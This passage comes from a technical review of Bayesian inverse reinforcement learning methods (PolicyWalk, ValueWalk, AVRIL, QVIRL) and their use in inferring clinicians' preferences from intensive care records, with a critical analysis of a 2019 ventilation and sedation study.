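The sum in the likelihood's denominator changes with the reward, so it affects which reward fits the data best. Ramachandran and Amir wrote it as a constant and dropped it from their convergence proof, but later papers write it out. Suppose clinicians extubate in three of four identical cases, β is 1, and a candidate reward gives extubating a Q-value of 1 and waiting 0. The numerators multiply to $e^3$. For a rival reward that gives both options a Q-value of 5, they multiply to $e^{20}$, about 24 million times as much, although this reward implies that clinicians have no preference between the options. With the sum included, the four decisions have a likelihood of 0.105 under the first reward and 0.063 under the rival.

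The posterior can also depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the doctor waits to extubate the patient whose risk of reintubation is 20% today and 10% tomorrow, and a day on the ventilator costs 1. With β at 1, this decision makes low values of the reintubation cost $c$ less probable, but it hardly distinguishes 60 from 600, because a doctor with either value would almost certainly wait. If the prior gives equal probability to every $c$ from 0 to 100, the posterior mean is about 55 days. If the prior extends to 1,000, the mean is about 506 days. More patients of the same kind would not help. The analyst would need patients for whom extubating today is only a little riskier than extubating tomorrow, because doctors with $c$ values of 60 and 600 might treat them differently.

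### How the assumed β drives confidence

Suppose the analyst considers only two rewards and gives them equal prior probability. Under the first, extubating has a Q-value of 1 and waiting has a Q-value of 0. Under the second, the values are reversed. Clinicians again extubate in three of four identical cases.

With β = 1, the first reward implies that clinicians extubate with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. The four decisions then have a probability of $0.73^3\times0.27$, which is 0.105. Under the second reward the probability is $0.27^3\times0.73$, or 0.014. The posterior probability of the first reward is therefore

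$$\frac{0.105}{0.105+0.014}\approx 0.88$$

With β = 3, the first reward implies extubation 95% of the time. The same calculation gives a likelihood of 0.041 for the first reward and 0.0001 for the second, so the posterior of the first rises to 0.998. The analyst goes from fairly confident to nearly certain on the same data. This happens because a larger β means clinicians choose the worse option less often, so three extubations out of four would be very unlikely if waiting were better.

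The odds in favour of the first reward are $e^{2\beta}$, because clinicians extubated two more times than they waited. With 30 extubations in 40 cases, the exponent is $20\beta$, and even at β = 1 the odds are 485 million to one. Treatment databases contain hundreds of thousands of decisions, so a Bayesian analysis can easily produce a very narrow posterior. How narrow it is depends on the assumed value of β and on the assumption that the decisions are independent.

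The records also contain some information about β. Averaged over the two rewards, the four decisions have a probability of 0.060 when β is 1 and 0.021 when β is 3, so the lower value fits better. But because the size of the rewards depends on β, we can learn about β from the records only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, as the Q-values of 1 and 0 do here.

### Preference elicitation

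Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat β as an unknown. They frame IRL as a case of *preference elicitation*, the decision-theory problem of working out from a person's choices which outcomes they prefer and by how much. Their model has one prior for the decision-maker's preferences and another for their behavior given those preferences. The second prior can take many forms, and could be as simple as an assumption that the policy falls short of the best one by some small amount.

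In their experiments they used the Boltzmann rule with a gamma prior on β that has a mean of 1 and makes values near zero the most probable. In the example of the four decisions, averaging over this prior lowers the posterior probability of the first reward to 0.76, because the prior gives weight to the possibility that clinicians choose almost at random and their choices reveal little. The same four decisions support a confidence of 0.76, 0.88 or 0.998, depending on what the analyst believes about clinicians' consistency.

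Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on random mazes and other randomly generated decision problems, using simulated demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann rule. The best policy for the inferred reward outperformed the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Designers of treatment recommenders hope for this result, but the simulated demonstrators made exactly the kind of mistakes that the algorithm assumed.

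On average, neither Ng and Russell's method nor the 2007 Bayesian method improved on the demonstrator in these tests. Ramachandran and Amir had reported much better results for their Bayesian method, which came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's did on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attribute the Bayesian method's poor results to its restrictive prior, and they call its likelihood ad hoc. In their tests, its results also depended heavily on the reward from which the search started.

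### What the posterior is good for

A posterior over rewards is unwieldy, so researchers summarise it. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the choice of summary can matter. Suppose a day on the ventilator carries a penalty of 1, and the posterior gives a 60% probability that the penalty for a reintubation is 5 and a 40% probability that it is 30.

The *most probable reward*, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, has a cost of 5. It is often the easiest summary to compute, and it links the Bayesian model to older methods. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most other early IRL methods can also be viewed as MAP estimation. The rules those methods use to pick one reward are thus comparable to priors,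 even if their designers never thought of them as beliefs about the expert.

The *posterior mean* is 15. This is the right cost to use for choosing a treatment, although it describes the clinicians poorly because the posterior gives a cost of 15 no probability. For the earlier patient with risks of 20% and 10%, waiting is worse than extubating by 0.5 if the true cost is 5, and extubating is worse by 2 if the true cost is 30. On average, waiting therefore loses $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ and extubating loses $0.4\times2=0.8$, so waiting is better. A doctor with a cost of 15 would also wait, whereas the MAP estimate of 5 favours extubation. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, in general, the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss. The proof works because the expected return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards.

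The spread of the posterior shows which preferences remain uncertain given the records. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this spread can guide the collection of new data and support risk-averse policies. One measure for such policies is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

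Suppose the posterior is now 90% for a cost of 5 and 10% for a cost of 30. The mean is 7.5, which favours extubating today, with Q-values of −1.5 for extubating and −1.75 for waiting. In the worst 10% of cases the cost is 30, and extubating scores −6 and waiting −4, so a policy that maximises CVaR waits. This policy guards against misjudging what the clinicians wanted. The Q-values already include the chance that this patient needs the tube back, and a policy can guard against either risk without guarding against the other.

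### Sampling rewards on a grid

With two candidate rewards, anyone can work out the posterior by hand. A realistic problem has a separate reward for each of many states, and the number of combinations is far too large to check them all. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves around a grid of reward values:

1. Start at a random point on the grid and find the optimal policy for that reward.
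2. Pick a neighbouring point at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values for the new reward, and from them its posterior probability relative to the current one.
4. Move there if the new reward is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio, so half the time for a reward that is half as probable.
5. Repeat many times.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited points approximates the posterior mean. The walk is an example of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a standard family of sampling methods. It uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so $P(D)$, which would be very hard to compute, cancels out.

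The third step takes the most computation. To calculate the Q-values for a new reward, the algorithm has to work out the best course of treatment from every state under that reward. PolicyWalk reduces this work by reusing the old policy. If that policy is still optimal, the new Q-values follow from a simple linear formula. If it isn't, the search for the new policy starts from the old one. Even so, each iteration poses a new planning problem, and a run may need thousands of iterations or more.

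Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the range of possible rewards to shrink as the number of states grows. They consider this harmless because dividing all rewards by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. But if β is fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled clinicians' choices closer to random. The guarantee is therefore least useful for large problems with consistent clinicians.

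In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured computing time on simple grids in which an agent moves from square to square. They counted effective samples, a count adjusted for the similarity of successive points on the walk. PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds per effective sample with 9 states and 246 seconds with 144 states. At 246 seconds each, a thousand effective samples take almost three days, and 144 states is very few for describing intensive care patients.

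Their own method, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation. It samples Q-values and derives the reward from them, which takes only a subtraction:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,E_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

For example, if waiting has a Q-value of −3, extubating tomorrow has a Q-value of −2, and there is no discounting, the reward for waiting is −1, which is the penalty for one day on the ventilator. ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample with 144 states. Part of the speedup came from a better way of proposing new points, which alone cut PolicyWalk's time from 246 seconds to 18.

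On the smallest grid, the two samplers produced matching posteriors. The goal square's true reward was 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative values, because an agent may hurry to the goal only to escape worse squares. The goal's reward could be negative only if the other rewards were negative too, and separate error bars for each reward would not show this dependence. Similarly, in intensive care, an early extubation is consistent with a doctor who is relaxed about reintubation or one who particularly dislikes keeping patients on ventilators.

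Bayesian IRL had few early clinical applications. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications* (2021), Asoh and colleagues applied it to diabetes patients' records in 2013 and described the results as preliminary. Yu and colleagues later used it in their study of ventilation and sedation.

### AVRIL: fitting the posterior instead of sampling it

Chan and van der Schaar identify three obstacles to using the sampling methods on medical data. The reward has to be a weighted sum of hand-picked features, the number of states has to be finite, and the algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every reward it evaluates. If each planning problem requires training a neural network for hours, solving thousands of them is infeasible.

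Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), uses *variational inference*. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, here the normal, and adjusts the mean and spread to match the true posterior as closely as possible. This replaces sampling with a single round of optimisation. AVRIL trains two neural networks at once. One takes a patient's state and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, which define the approximate posterior $q$. The other outputs the Q-value of each treatment. Because both are neural networks, the reward can be any smooth function of continuous measurements, which removes the first two obstacles.

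For each recorded step, in which a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ and then treatment $a'$ in the next state $s'$, training maximises the sum of three terms:

$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}\;-\;D_{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)\;+\;\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term is the Boltzmann likelihood, which is higher when the Q-network better predicts the clinicians' treatments. Training on this term alone would amount to behavioural cloning.

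The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior $p$, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The reward distribution therefore stays at the prior unless the records support a different one.

The third term connects the two networks. The difference $Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$ is the reward that the Q-values imply for this step, and the term is large when that reward is probable under the approximate posterior. The analyst sets the term's weight, λ, by hand.

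This third term removes the planning problem, since the Q-values and the rewards adjust to each other during training. It also contains AVRIL's main approximation. Every reward function has its own Q-values, so a distribution over rewards should come with a distribution over Q-values. AVRIL learns a single set of Q-values for the whole distribution, an idea Chan and van der Schaar call "theoretically suspect". AVRIL also uses only the next state the patient reached, while the exact formula averages over all the states the patient might have reached.

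The reported uncertainty therefore depends partly on λ. For example, if a state and treatment occur once in the records with an implied reward of 0, the sum of the second and third terms is largest when the variance is $1-\lambda$, for any λ below 1. With the same evidence, the standard deviation is then 0.71 if the analyst sets λ to 0.5 and 0.32 if the analyst sets it to 0.9.

### AVRIL on intensive care records

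Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III with one decision per day. The first task was to choose whether to ventilate the patient. The second added the choice of whether to give antibiotics, which makes four possible actions. They measured action matching on patients withheld from training.

| Method | Ventilation | Ventilation and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| AVRIL's Q-network | 89.1% | 75.4% |
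| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| Energy-based imitation (no explicit reward) | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| Behavioural cloning | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' successor features | 86.9% | 68.3% |

AVRIL has the highest figures in both tasks, with a clear lead in the second. But its predictions come from the Q-network, which is trained directly to predict what clinicians did. The second row is a better test of the reward, because there Chan and van der Schaar trained a new policy to maximise AVRIL's reward. That policy matched clinicians about as often as behavioural cloning did in the first task and slightly more often in the second, so the reward evidently retains much of the information in the clinicians' choices.

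The ventilation figures are also less impressive than they look, because patients often stay on a ventilator for days and a rule that repeats yesterday's treatment might match most decisions. Chan and van der Schaar did not include such a rule in the comparison.

They also examined the reward itself. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose steeply as blood oxygen fell below the average, as clinicians would expect. In a simpler version, where the reward was a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, blood pressure had the largest weight. They take this as a sign that the reward is sensible, because blood pressure is an important indicator of health. However, neither ventilation nor antibiotics directly treats abnormal blood pressure. The weight may show what clinicians were aiming for, or may only reflect how ill the patients were when they received these treatments.

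Nobody knows the true reward in MIMIC, so Chan and van der Schaar checked the uncertainty on an artificial grid of 100 squares with a reward in one corner. The standard deviation of the estimated reward was close to zero where the demonstrations often went and stayed near its maximum in the region they never reached. AVRIL gave the correct corner the highest reward, but it also assigned 0.8, on a scale where the goal scored 1, to a worthless square two steps away. The standard deviation there was also 0.8, so a careful reader would not have trusted the estimate. In hospital data, a similarly high standard deviation would be a reason not to interpret the reward for kinds of patients who hardly appear in the records.

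However, when AVRIL has only treatment records, it cannot learn from what clinicians avoid, such as a dangerous drug combination. Bajgar and colleagues showed this limitation in 2024 with a nine-square grid in which one square carried a penalty of 30 and the demonstrator always went round it. Their own method, ValueWalk, had a model of where each move led and inferred that the square was bad. AVRIL had no such model and rated the square no worse than most others. Bajgar and colleagues note that ValueWalk would have the same defect without its model.

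In the same test, AVRIL was overconfident. For some squares its posterior was about four times narrower than ValueWalk's, and it gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the penalty square. This happens because AVRIL settles on a single set of Q-values, so its posterior covers only rewards that fit those values and leaves out rewards that fit other, equally plausible ones. The advantage of this approach is speed. On three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, AVRIL finished in one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took between two and 19 hours.

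### A distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) presents QVIRL, a method that combines AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's reversed calculation. QVIRL fits a normal distribution to the Q-values themselves instead of estimating a single set, then derives the distribution of rewards by the same subtraction that ValueWalk uses.

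QVIRL also tracks how the Q-values vary together. Clinicians' choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, so the records may give a precise estimate of a difference while leaving both values uncertain. Suppose the Q-values of extubating and waiting each have a standard deviation of 2. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.8. If their correlation is 0.98, that falls to 0.4, and the analyst can be surer which option the clinicians considered better.

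QVIRL makes two approximations of its own. First, the subtraction involves the largest of several uncertain Q-values, which is not normally distributed, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution that has about the same mean and variance. Second, the likelihood is an average over all plausible Q-values, which QVIRL approximates with a formula that moves the choice probabilities towards even odds as the uncertainty grows. For example, with β = 1 and a Q-value advantage of exactly 1, the probability of extubation is 73%. If the advantage has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 66%.

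Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with five short demonstrations, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward within the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
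| Return of the risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |
| Return in the worst 10% of cases, mean-reward policy | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Return in the worst 10% of cases, risk-averse policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

A 90% interval should contain the true reward nine times out of ten. QVIRL's intervals met this standard, but AVRIL's contained the true reward only about half the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned AVRIL's λ to match the reference as closely as possible. They also found AVRIL very sensitive to λ. When λ was too low, the posterior went back to the prior, and when it was too high, the posterior shrank almost to a point. An AVRIL interval from clinical data is therefore weak evidence about how certain to be about a clinician's preferences.

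The risk-averse policies in these tests maximised CVaR, the average return under the worst 10% of rewards in each method's own posterior. The last two rows of the table show how they performed under the worst 10% of ValueWalk's posterior. For QVIRL, risk aversion barely improved the worst cases and lowered the return under the true reward by about four points. For AVRIL it helped a great deal, but only because the policy for the mean reward was worse than random. Risk aversion depends on the extremes of the posterior, which are the hardest part to approximate, and Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that QVIRL is less accurate there than at the mean.

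QVIRL also handled much larger problems, learning two Atari games from raw screen images and 20 demonstrations. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, it averaged 19.7 points and AVRIL averaged −5.2. The scores were close in Space Invaders, with 701 for QVIRL and 658 for AVRIL. A leading imitation method without a posterior did slightly better than QVIRL in both games.

In another experiment on the random grids, an algorithm used the uncertainty to choose the starting squares for the expert's next demonstrations. It learned almost as quickly with QVIRL's posterior as with ValueWalk's, but with AVRIL's it stopped improving after about ten requests. Doctors can't repeat a patient's treatment from a chosen starting point, but researchers could use the same approach to select hypothetical cases for a choice experiment.

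Bajgar and colleagues did not test QVIRL on clinical data, where it would lack two advantages. On the grids, they gave it the transition probabilities. For continuous problems, they recommend training it on additional transitions from outside the expert's demonstrations, for example by letting the learned policy act in the environment. Researchers with only treatment records don't know the transition probabilities and can't collect additional transitions. The simulated experts on the grids also followed the Boltzmann rule with a β of 2, whereas real clinicians' β is unknown and they may not follow the rule at all. An interval that contains the true reward nine times out of ten on the grids may therefore do so far less often for real clinicians.

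## What did the Bayesian study of ventilation and sedation find?

Yu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that clinicians prioritize stable vital signs and the time a patient spends on the ventilator. Their study was an early clinical use of Bayesian IRL, and later papers still cite it.

Yu and colleagues took their reward formula from *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) and used an algorithm to set its weights. Prasad and colleagues had written the reward by hand, guided by the extubation criteria at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and had used ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a better policy. The resulting policy was sensitive to how they weighted the parts of the reward, and they suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a more principled way to set the weights.

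### A reward with seven weights

The first part of the reward concerns vital signs:

$$r^{\text{vitals}}=C_1\sum_v\left[\sigma(v_t-v_{\min})-\sigma(v_t-v_{\max})+\tfrac12\right]-C_2\max\left(0,\frac{|v_{t+1}-v_t|}{v_t}-0.2\right)$$

Here $v$ is breathing rate, heart rate or arterial pH (the acidity of the blood), and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A heart rate contributes 1.5 when it is well inside its range and 0.5 when it is well outside. The second term penalises a change of more than 20% from one step to the next.

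The other two parts depend on whether the patient is on the ventilator at the start and end of each ten-minute step. The weights must be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The last column gives the values the algorithm learned.

| Weight | Effect in the printed formula | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Adds for vital signs within range | 0.26 |
| $C_2$ | Subtracts for sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
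| $C_3$ | Adds for taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| $C_4$ | Adds for each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| $C_5$ | Subtracts for each unmet oxygenation criterion while off it | 0.08 |
| $C_6$ | Adds for each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| $C_7$ | Subtracts for putting the patient on the ventilator | 0.02 |

The dose of the sedative propofol affects the reward only through what happens to the vital signs and the ventilator afterwards, so the weights can't show how clinicians trade off deep sedation against light.

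The formula also gives pH too little weight. A rise in heart rate from 120 to 140, which crosses the limit of 130, lowers the sum by almost 1. A fall in pH from a healthy 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 lowers it by at most 0.1, because pH varies over such a small numerical range. Yu and colleagues don't report rescaling the measurements first. If they didn't, the reward's measure of "physiological stability" depends almost entirely on heart rate and breathing rate.

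### From records to weights

Both teams started with 8,860 admissions of ventilated adults in MIMIC-III and dropped patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or did not leave hospital successfully. Yu and colleagues then kept the 707 admissions in which the patient received propofol, using 566 for training and 141 for testing. They fitted smooth curves to the irregular measurements to get a value every ten minutes, which produced 285,500 training steps and 150,100 test steps. Training admissions therefore averaged 3.5 days and test admissions 7.4 days, and they don't explain this large imbalance.

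Prasad and colleagues described each patient with 32 features. The later study used 13 features and omitted, among others, the level of sedation, the current sedative doses, the time already spent on the ventilator and the number of earlier intubations. The algorithm therefore had to recommend a propofol dose without the current dose as an input.

Yu and colleagues first tried the apprenticeship learning method of Abbeel and Ng, but the policy did not converge. The method compares feature totals, which depended heavily on how long patients stayed and how often staff intubated them. If two patients get identical care but one stays twice as long, that patient's totals can be twice as large. Length of stay also reflects the patient's condition and the shortage of beds, so the totals did not separate good treatment from bad.

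Bayesian IRL avoids this comparison because its likelihood function evaluates each decision separately. But it still treats an extubation hastened by a bed shortage as evidence of the doctor's preferences.

For every candidate set of weights, the algorithm needs Q-values. Yu and colleagues estimated them with *fitted Q-iteration*, which works directly from recorded steps:

1. Train a regression model to predict the immediate reward from the state and the action.
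2. Train it again to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, using the first model's estimate of that value.
3. Repeat, so that each round looks one step further ahead.

Yu and colleagues used boosted decision trees as the regression model and 10,000 recorded steps in each round. The Q-values settled after about 40 rounds. Forty ten-minute steps are less than seven hours, so rewards further away than that can have had little influence. The discount factor isn't reported, but a value of 0.9 would make the Q-values settle at roughly this speed, since $0.9^{40}$ is about 0.015. When an extubation fails, the patient may go back on the ventilator two or three days later, which would be too late to affect these Q-values much.

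### Reading the learned weights

Yu and colleagues compared the learned weights with equal weights of 1/7, or about 0.14. The weights for vital signs in range ($C_1$) and for time on the ventilator ($C_6$) were about twice that, so the researchers took these two criteria to be the clinicians' priorities.

But the size of a weight is a poor guide to priority when the terms apply at different rates. An extubation adds 0.18 to the reward once, while a heart rate that stays out of range for a day subtracts 0.26 at each of 144 steps, or about 37 in total. Doubling $C_3$ would hardly change the balance between the two.

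The smallest weight is implausible if $C_6$ is a penalty, as Yu and colleagues describe it. Ten minutes on the ventilator would then carry a penalty of 0.28, and putting a patient back on it a penalty of 0.02. Apart from the ventilator time that follows, a reintubation would be as bad as 43 seconds of ventilation, which no intensive care doctor believes. The short planning horizon is one possible explanation. If a later reintubation hardly affects the Q-values, its weight has little effect on which extubations look worthwhile, and the records can't determine the weight.

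### Equal weights do almost as well

To check the weights, Yu and colleagues measured how often the resulting policy chose the clinicians' action in the 141 test admissions. They compared this policy with others based on equal weights and on three sets of random weights.

| Weights | $C_4$ (off) | $C_6$ (on) | Ventilation match | Sedation match | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
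| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The learned weights beat equal weights by 0.4 percentage points on the joint action, or about 600 steps out of 150,100. That is about 40 minutes of an average week-long stay. Yu and colleagues give no confidence interval, and with only 141 patients, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. On sedation, one of the random sets of weights did as well as the learned weights.

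The two best policies therefore behave almost identically even though their weights differ a lot, which Yu and colleagues call surprising. Riachi and colleagues infer that a wide range of weights may lead to similar policies. They suggest that the terms overlap because a failed extubation both upsets the vital signs and adds hours on the ventilator, so a penalty on one can substitute for a penalty on the other.

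This undermines a second finding, that clinicians attend to heart rate and breathing rate more than to the oxygenation criteria. That finding is based on feature importance, which is how much a policy relies on each input when it picks an action. Age, heart rate and breathing rate ranked highest for the learned weights, but they also ranked highest for equal weights, which don't come from clinicians' behaviour. Feature importance doesn't measure preference anyway, since age ranked first even though the reward doesn't include it.

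The ranking also varies between studies. Using the same database and nearly the same reward, Prasad and colleagues found that blood oxygen pressure, pH and the ventilator's oxygen settings mattered most, while heart rate and breathing rate mattered little.

### Leaving things as they are

Riachi and colleagues call the 99.7% match on ventilation unsurprising, because there are only two options and changes are rare. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the algorithm learned when doctors extubate. They recommend reporting precision (the share of recommended extubations that clinicians carried out) and recall (the share of actual extubations that the policy recommended).

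Neither team considers how well a rule that always keeps a patient's current ventilation status would score, but the published counts allow a rough estimate. The rule is wrong only when a patient goes on or off the ventilator. If each of the 141 patients has two such changes, the rule makes 282 errors in 150,100 steps and scores 99.8%. It scores 99.7% with three changes per patient and 99.6% with four. Because the state includes whether the patient is currently on the ventilator, the learned policy could have reached its score without ever picking the right moment for an extubation.

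A follow-up by the same first author, *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2020), points to the same conclusion. Yu, Ren and Dong replaced IRL with two other algorithms trained on the same task, one of which also learned to imitate the clinicians. Both matched more than 99% of the clinicians' ventilation decisions.

Sedation is the harder test, because there are four dose levels and random choice would match 25%. The learned policy matched 54.2%, which is clearly better, but Yu and colleagues don't report how often clinicians used the most common level or left the dose unchanged. It is therefore unclear how much of the 54.2% reflects anything learned about sedation. Prasad and colleagues matched 58% with hand-set weights, although they combined six sedatives into one scale and included the current doses in the state.

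### A cost with a plus sign

Yu and colleagues describe the sixth term as the cost of each additional hour on the ventilator. The formula they print adds it:

$$r^{\text{vent on}}=\begin{cases}+C_6 & \text{if the patient was already on the ventilator}\\-C_7 & \text{if the patient was off it}\end{cases}$$

The 2017 formula from Prasad and colleagues has the same plus sign, and they also describe the term as a negative reward. They don't print their weights, so they may have used a negative $C_6$. Yu and colleagues could not have done so, because they restricted every weight to between 0 and 1.

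The plus sign may be a printing error. If the code subtracted the term, a weight of 0.28 does mean a strong dislike of ventilator time. If the code followed the printed formula, the result means the opposite, because clinicians would gain 0.28 from each ten minutes on the ventilator and only 0.12 from each ten minutes off it.

The rates at which the policies matched clinicians' decisions fit the plus sign better. With a plus sign, the learned and equal weights give at least as much reward for a step on the ventilator as for a step off it, while all three random sets give less. The policies from the learned and equal weights matched nearly every ventilation decision, and the other three matched fewer than half. With a minus sign, all five sets of weights would give more reward for a step off the ventilator, and the difference would be largest for the learned weights, at 0.40 per step. The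 learned policy should then have disagreed constantly with clinicians who kept patients ventilated for days.

This evidence is indirect, because the vital signs and oxygenation criteria also influence the policies. The plus sign is also puzzling, because with the learned weights it would reward putting a patient who is breathing unaided back on the ventilator, which clinicians seldom do without a medical reason. Only the original code could settle the matter. Until someone checks it, the study is not good evidence that clinicians want to shorten ventilation, even if that is plausible on other grounds.

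### Why the "expert" cases matched worst

Yu and colleagues also divided the test admissions by how well weaning had gone. They labelled an admission "expert" if staff intubated the patient once and the *spontaneous breathing trials*, in which the patient breathes with little or no help from the machine, succeeded. The other groups were admissions with one intubation and a failed trial, and admissions with several intubations.

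| Sedation match | Expert | One intubation, failed trial | Several intubations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 44.5% | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 44.4% | 48.4% | 62.8% |

The method did worse on experts' decisions than on non-experts', which is surprising because it assumes that decisions are near-optimal. Yu and colleagues argue that experts' rewards are harder to derive, while non-experts' rewards are far from the true ones, and that this larger bias makes it easier for the algorithm to explore the space of rewards.

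The equal-weights policy rules this out as the main cause, because it shows the same gap without any search for a reward. The algorithm also learned a single reward from the training admissions, rather than separate rewards for experts and non-experts. In the 2020 follow-up, which did not infer a reward either, the algorithm that imitated clinicians again matched sedation best in patients with several intubations, at 47%, compared with 37% in expert cases.

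A simpler explanation is that sedation is more predictable in these patients, for example because they may spend long periods at one dose level. This is a guess, since Yu and colleagues don't give the mix of doses in each group, but it would be easy to check.

For the three group figures to average 54.2%, patients with several intubations must account for between 38% and 51% of the test steps. Much of the agreement with clinicians therefore comes from cases that the study classes as non-expert. That label is also questionable, because a patient can fail a breathing trial when the lungs have not recovered, even if every decision was sound.

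### One set of weights, with no spread

Yu and colleagues report a single set of reward weights, although the main advantage of Bayesian IRL is that it returns a distribution over rewards. Their published algorithm moves through a grid of weights, much as PolicyWalk does, but outputs only the set at which it stops. They give no posterior mean, interval or sample of other plausible weights, and no value for the rationality parameter β.

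The study reports that the weights "finally stabilized", but a sampler that works properly keeps moving among all the plausible rewards. The study ran the algorithm from two starting points, all zeros and equal weights, to compare how quickly the fit improved. It doesn't report whether both runs ended at the same weights, which would have been useful to know.

Even a narrow posterior would not have been very reassuring, because the likelihood treats the recorded decisions as independent, and successive ten-minute steps in the same patient are far from independent.

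### What later researchers did with it

Reviewers have repeated the findings with few reservations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) report the preference for stable vital signs over oxygenation and credit the learned policy with shorter weaning and fewer reintubations than clinicians achieved. Yu and colleagues claim in their conclusion that their approach outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning on vital signs and reintubations, but they present no figures for either outcome.

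Prasad and colleagues reported in 2017 that reintubations were more frequent in admissions where care had differed more from their policy. That pattern doesn't show that following the policy would have helped, because the sickest patients are more likely to need reintubation and are also harder to predict.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 analysis on another database or with the sign of the sixth term corrected. The nearest thing to a comparison is *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019), which appeared a month later. Prasad and colleagues studied 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions in hourly steps and penalized ventilation beyond 48 hours, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. They looked for all sets of weights on these penalties that pass two tests, rather than a single best set. The best policy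 under the weights must earn roughly the same return as clinicians' own decisions, and the records must allow a fairly confident estimate of that policy's return.

The weights that passed were mostly those with a large penalty for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours cautious weaning. This agrees with Yu and colleagues about vital signs, though the patients overlap and the two rewards differ. It gives no support to the idea that clinicians are in a hurry to end ventilation. Prasad and colleagues also suggest that the caution may be a bias in clinicians' behaviour, which a designer might not want to copy. (Their printed formula has a slip too: it gives a bonus during the first 48 hours on the ventilator and no penalty afterwards.)

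They then searched for the acceptable weights closest to a designer's first proposal. A proposal that penalised only ventilator time led to weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05 for the three penalties, while a proposal of equal weights led to 0.16, 0.43 and 0.40. The weight on ventilator time, the first of the three, therefore depended heavily on the proposal, even though both results met the search's criterion for compatibility with the same records.

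Not all recent work on these treatments uses inferred rewards. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) covers doses of propofol and three other kinds of drug across 47,144 intensive care stays. The researchers chose the goals themselves, which were pain relief and survival to 30 days after discharge.

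## What have studies of hypotension, sepsis and other conditions found?

Staff seldom start or stop ventilation, so the study of ventilation and sedation had few changes of treatment for researchers to learn from. Low blood pressure, or *hypotension*, gives them more, because intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which they can adjust from hour to hour. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out that several guidelines exist but doctors disagree on how to apply them. The records should therefore contain some differences of judgement.

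### Hypotension

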